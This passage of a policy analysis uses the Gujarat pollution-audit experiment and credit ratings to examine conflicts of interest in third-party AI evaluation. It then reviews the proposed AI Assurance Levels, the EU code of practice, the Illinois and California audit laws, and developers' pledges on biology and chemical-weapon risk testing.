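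Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, despite existing rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some had probably not taken them.

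The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. By random assignment, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average.
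- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know in advance about the checks. At those plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

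Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. This suggests that the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Better pay alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the fee rose by an average of 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than taking no measurements. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeating some readings achieves little if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win its next client.

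### Would the same system work for biological tests?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. One difficulty for biology is checking the auditor's work. A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the numbers. A second team could also rerun a fifth of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test on the same version of a model at very little cost, but checking an uplift study would be far more expensive.

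Some judgements have no correct answer. Two honest panels could disagree about whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts without either filing a false report. Paying the first panel a bonus for agreeing with the second would reward it for guessing what other experts would think.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The experiment in Gujarat used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. If a fund refused to send Anthropic any supplier that had contributed to the company's tests of Mythos 5.1, Battelle would be the only one of NIST's five suppliers left.

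Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to clean up once auditors began reporting honestly. American developers face no comparable penalty for a worrying biology result, so honest reports might have less effect. A better way of paying testers also wouldn't stop a developer from choosing which version of a model to provide for testing. Plants could similarly run their pollution controls on the day of an audit, because they knew the date in advance.

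The failure of Gujarat's old system may be more instructive for AI than the success of the new one. Certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion did not keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. Similar rules for AI evaluators could fail in the same way. One difference in AI's favour is that SecureBio publishes some of its reports and critics read them closely, whereas the regulator in Gujarat barely reviewed the audits it received.

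Credit ratings provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake. The payment methods weren't randomly assigned, so the agencies may have differed in other ways, but payment is a natural explanation for why the gap grew with the business at stake.

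A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single credit rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Separating the people who judge from the people who win clients may therefore help, even when they share an employer.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Reformers also have to decide how deep an audit should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Under their proposal, auditors would test a company's models and also use unpublished information to check its safety claims, decisions and security.

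They want audits to cover whole companies because a favourable result for one product can be misleading if the company has a riskier system elsewhere. For example, an evaluator could have found the public version of Claude well protected and missed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

| Level | Usual length | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
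| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Accredited auditors, waiting periods between jobs, income from several clients, disclosed contract terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Payment from someone other than the audited company, stricter financial disclosure, an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

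At AAL-1, auditors can test several versions of a model, with and without its safety classifiers, and see a limited amount of internal material. They largely accept what the company tells them. SecureBio spent eight days testing GPT-5.5, less time than a typical audit at this level takes, and examined the model, not OpenAI's decision-making. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first AAL-1 audits, though the review did not cover biology.

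At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could find that a company had published only its most reassuring biology results. AAL-3 adds access to training data and the authority to investigate anything in the company. AAL-4, which is based partly on ideas from arms control, is meant to catch deliberate deception, such as a secret training run.

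Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, the developer may pay its own auditor. Only AAL-3 requires outside payment, and they thought that level might be possible in early 2027 at best. They also called for progress on other ways to pay by the end of 2026. These don't have to wait for new technology, since a fund could pay for an AAL-1 audit now.

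The requirement to have several clients could be hard to meet in biology. In other industries, an auditor often has to be careful once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator with six equally large clients and no other income would get almost 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers.

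Very uncertain cost estimates suggest that audits would be affordable for companies but expensive for governments. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the five developers with CAISI agreements would cost at least $5 million, about half of CAISI's budget. That money would have to cover hacking, security and other risks as well as biology.

The proposal's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, which promotes outside audits, and several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Some of these organizations could gain work or influence if governments adopted the proposal. But its argument for paying auditors differently doesn't obviously serve that interest, since an evaluator with good clients might prefer to keep them.

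### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, separate from the Commission's power to test models itself. Brundage and colleagues report that the code requires signatories to undergo independent outside evaluations, including after a model goes on the market. They classify the code as fully covering intentional misuse, in which they include biological and chemical weapons.

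The developer has to find the evaluator, so it makes the choice and presumably pays. The duty applies only if qualified evaluators are available, which is a significant exception because the field has so few.

Signing is voluntary, but the Commission presumes that companies that sign are following the AI Act. By January 2026, many developers had signed, while Meta and Chinese AI companies had not.

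### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's frontier AI law requires annual independent audits, unlike the earlier laws in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's main safety requirements. This applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

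The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The auditor's report must describe any important failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers biological and chemical weapons indirectly. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing such a weapon, if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain how they set thresholds for this kind of risk and how they use third parties to assess it. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model.

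None of this requires the auditor to run a biology test. A company could write a lenient threshold, follow it and pass the audit. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers a model that only organises published virology, although organising it could be the help a novice needs.

The Act makes it harder to change a threshold quietly. A large developer must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. But Anthropic called its 2026 rewording of CB-2 a clarification, so a company and its auditor could disagree about whether such a change is material.

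It's also unclear which biology specialists could take part. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so a lawyer might have to decide whether the OpenAI Foundation's grant would prevent SecureBio from auditing OpenAI. An accounting or consulting firm could lead the audit and bring in biologists, but the biologists' conflicts would matter too.

The Illinois system resembles Gujarat's old one in that the law requires an audit and the company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois improves on it by adding a public report and banning pay that depends on the audit's result, but a lenient auditor would still have a better chance of being rehired.

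### California's registers of auditors

California started with two laws on AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed together in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system for selecting and regulating these organisations, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups on standards and criteria. Organisations must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them, and they will later report to the agency and the legislature every year.

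The state therefore decides who is qualified, which could help create the accredited auditors that AAL-2 requires. The summary doesn't mention any requirement that developers hire an auditor, or any public money to pay for one. A developer that wanted an assessment would presumably choose and pay for it.

An early draft gave companies more reason to take part. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. The draft also required certifying bodies to explain how they would deal with chemical and biological threats. Neither provision appears in the summary of the final law. Dropping the legal protection removed the risk that a weak certificate would protect a careless company from liability, but it probably also reduced demand for audits.

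### Developers' proposals and pledges

In June, Anthropic asked for stricter rules than any of these laws contain. It proposed that the US government require large developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law passing. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, and thought a government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's job.

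Under one enforcement option in Anthropic's proposal, the government could stop a company from releasing new models if the evaluator had too little time or access. That would address a weakness of current biology tests. However, the proposal's four priority risks include biological weapons but not chemical ones. Anthropic also offered options to prevent government overreach, such as making the agency go to court before imposing a penalty. Those limits would reduce political control and also benefit Anthropic.

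In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. It isn't clear who will choose or pay these evaluators, or whether any of them will be biologists. If each company hires its own, the evaluators will have better access than today's outside testers but the same reason to avoid upsetting a client.

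The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. That suggests each company will choose and pay its own auditor, though the terms may differ. An auditor who checked only a company's internal controls could approve them without anyone outside the company testing its models on biology or chemistry.
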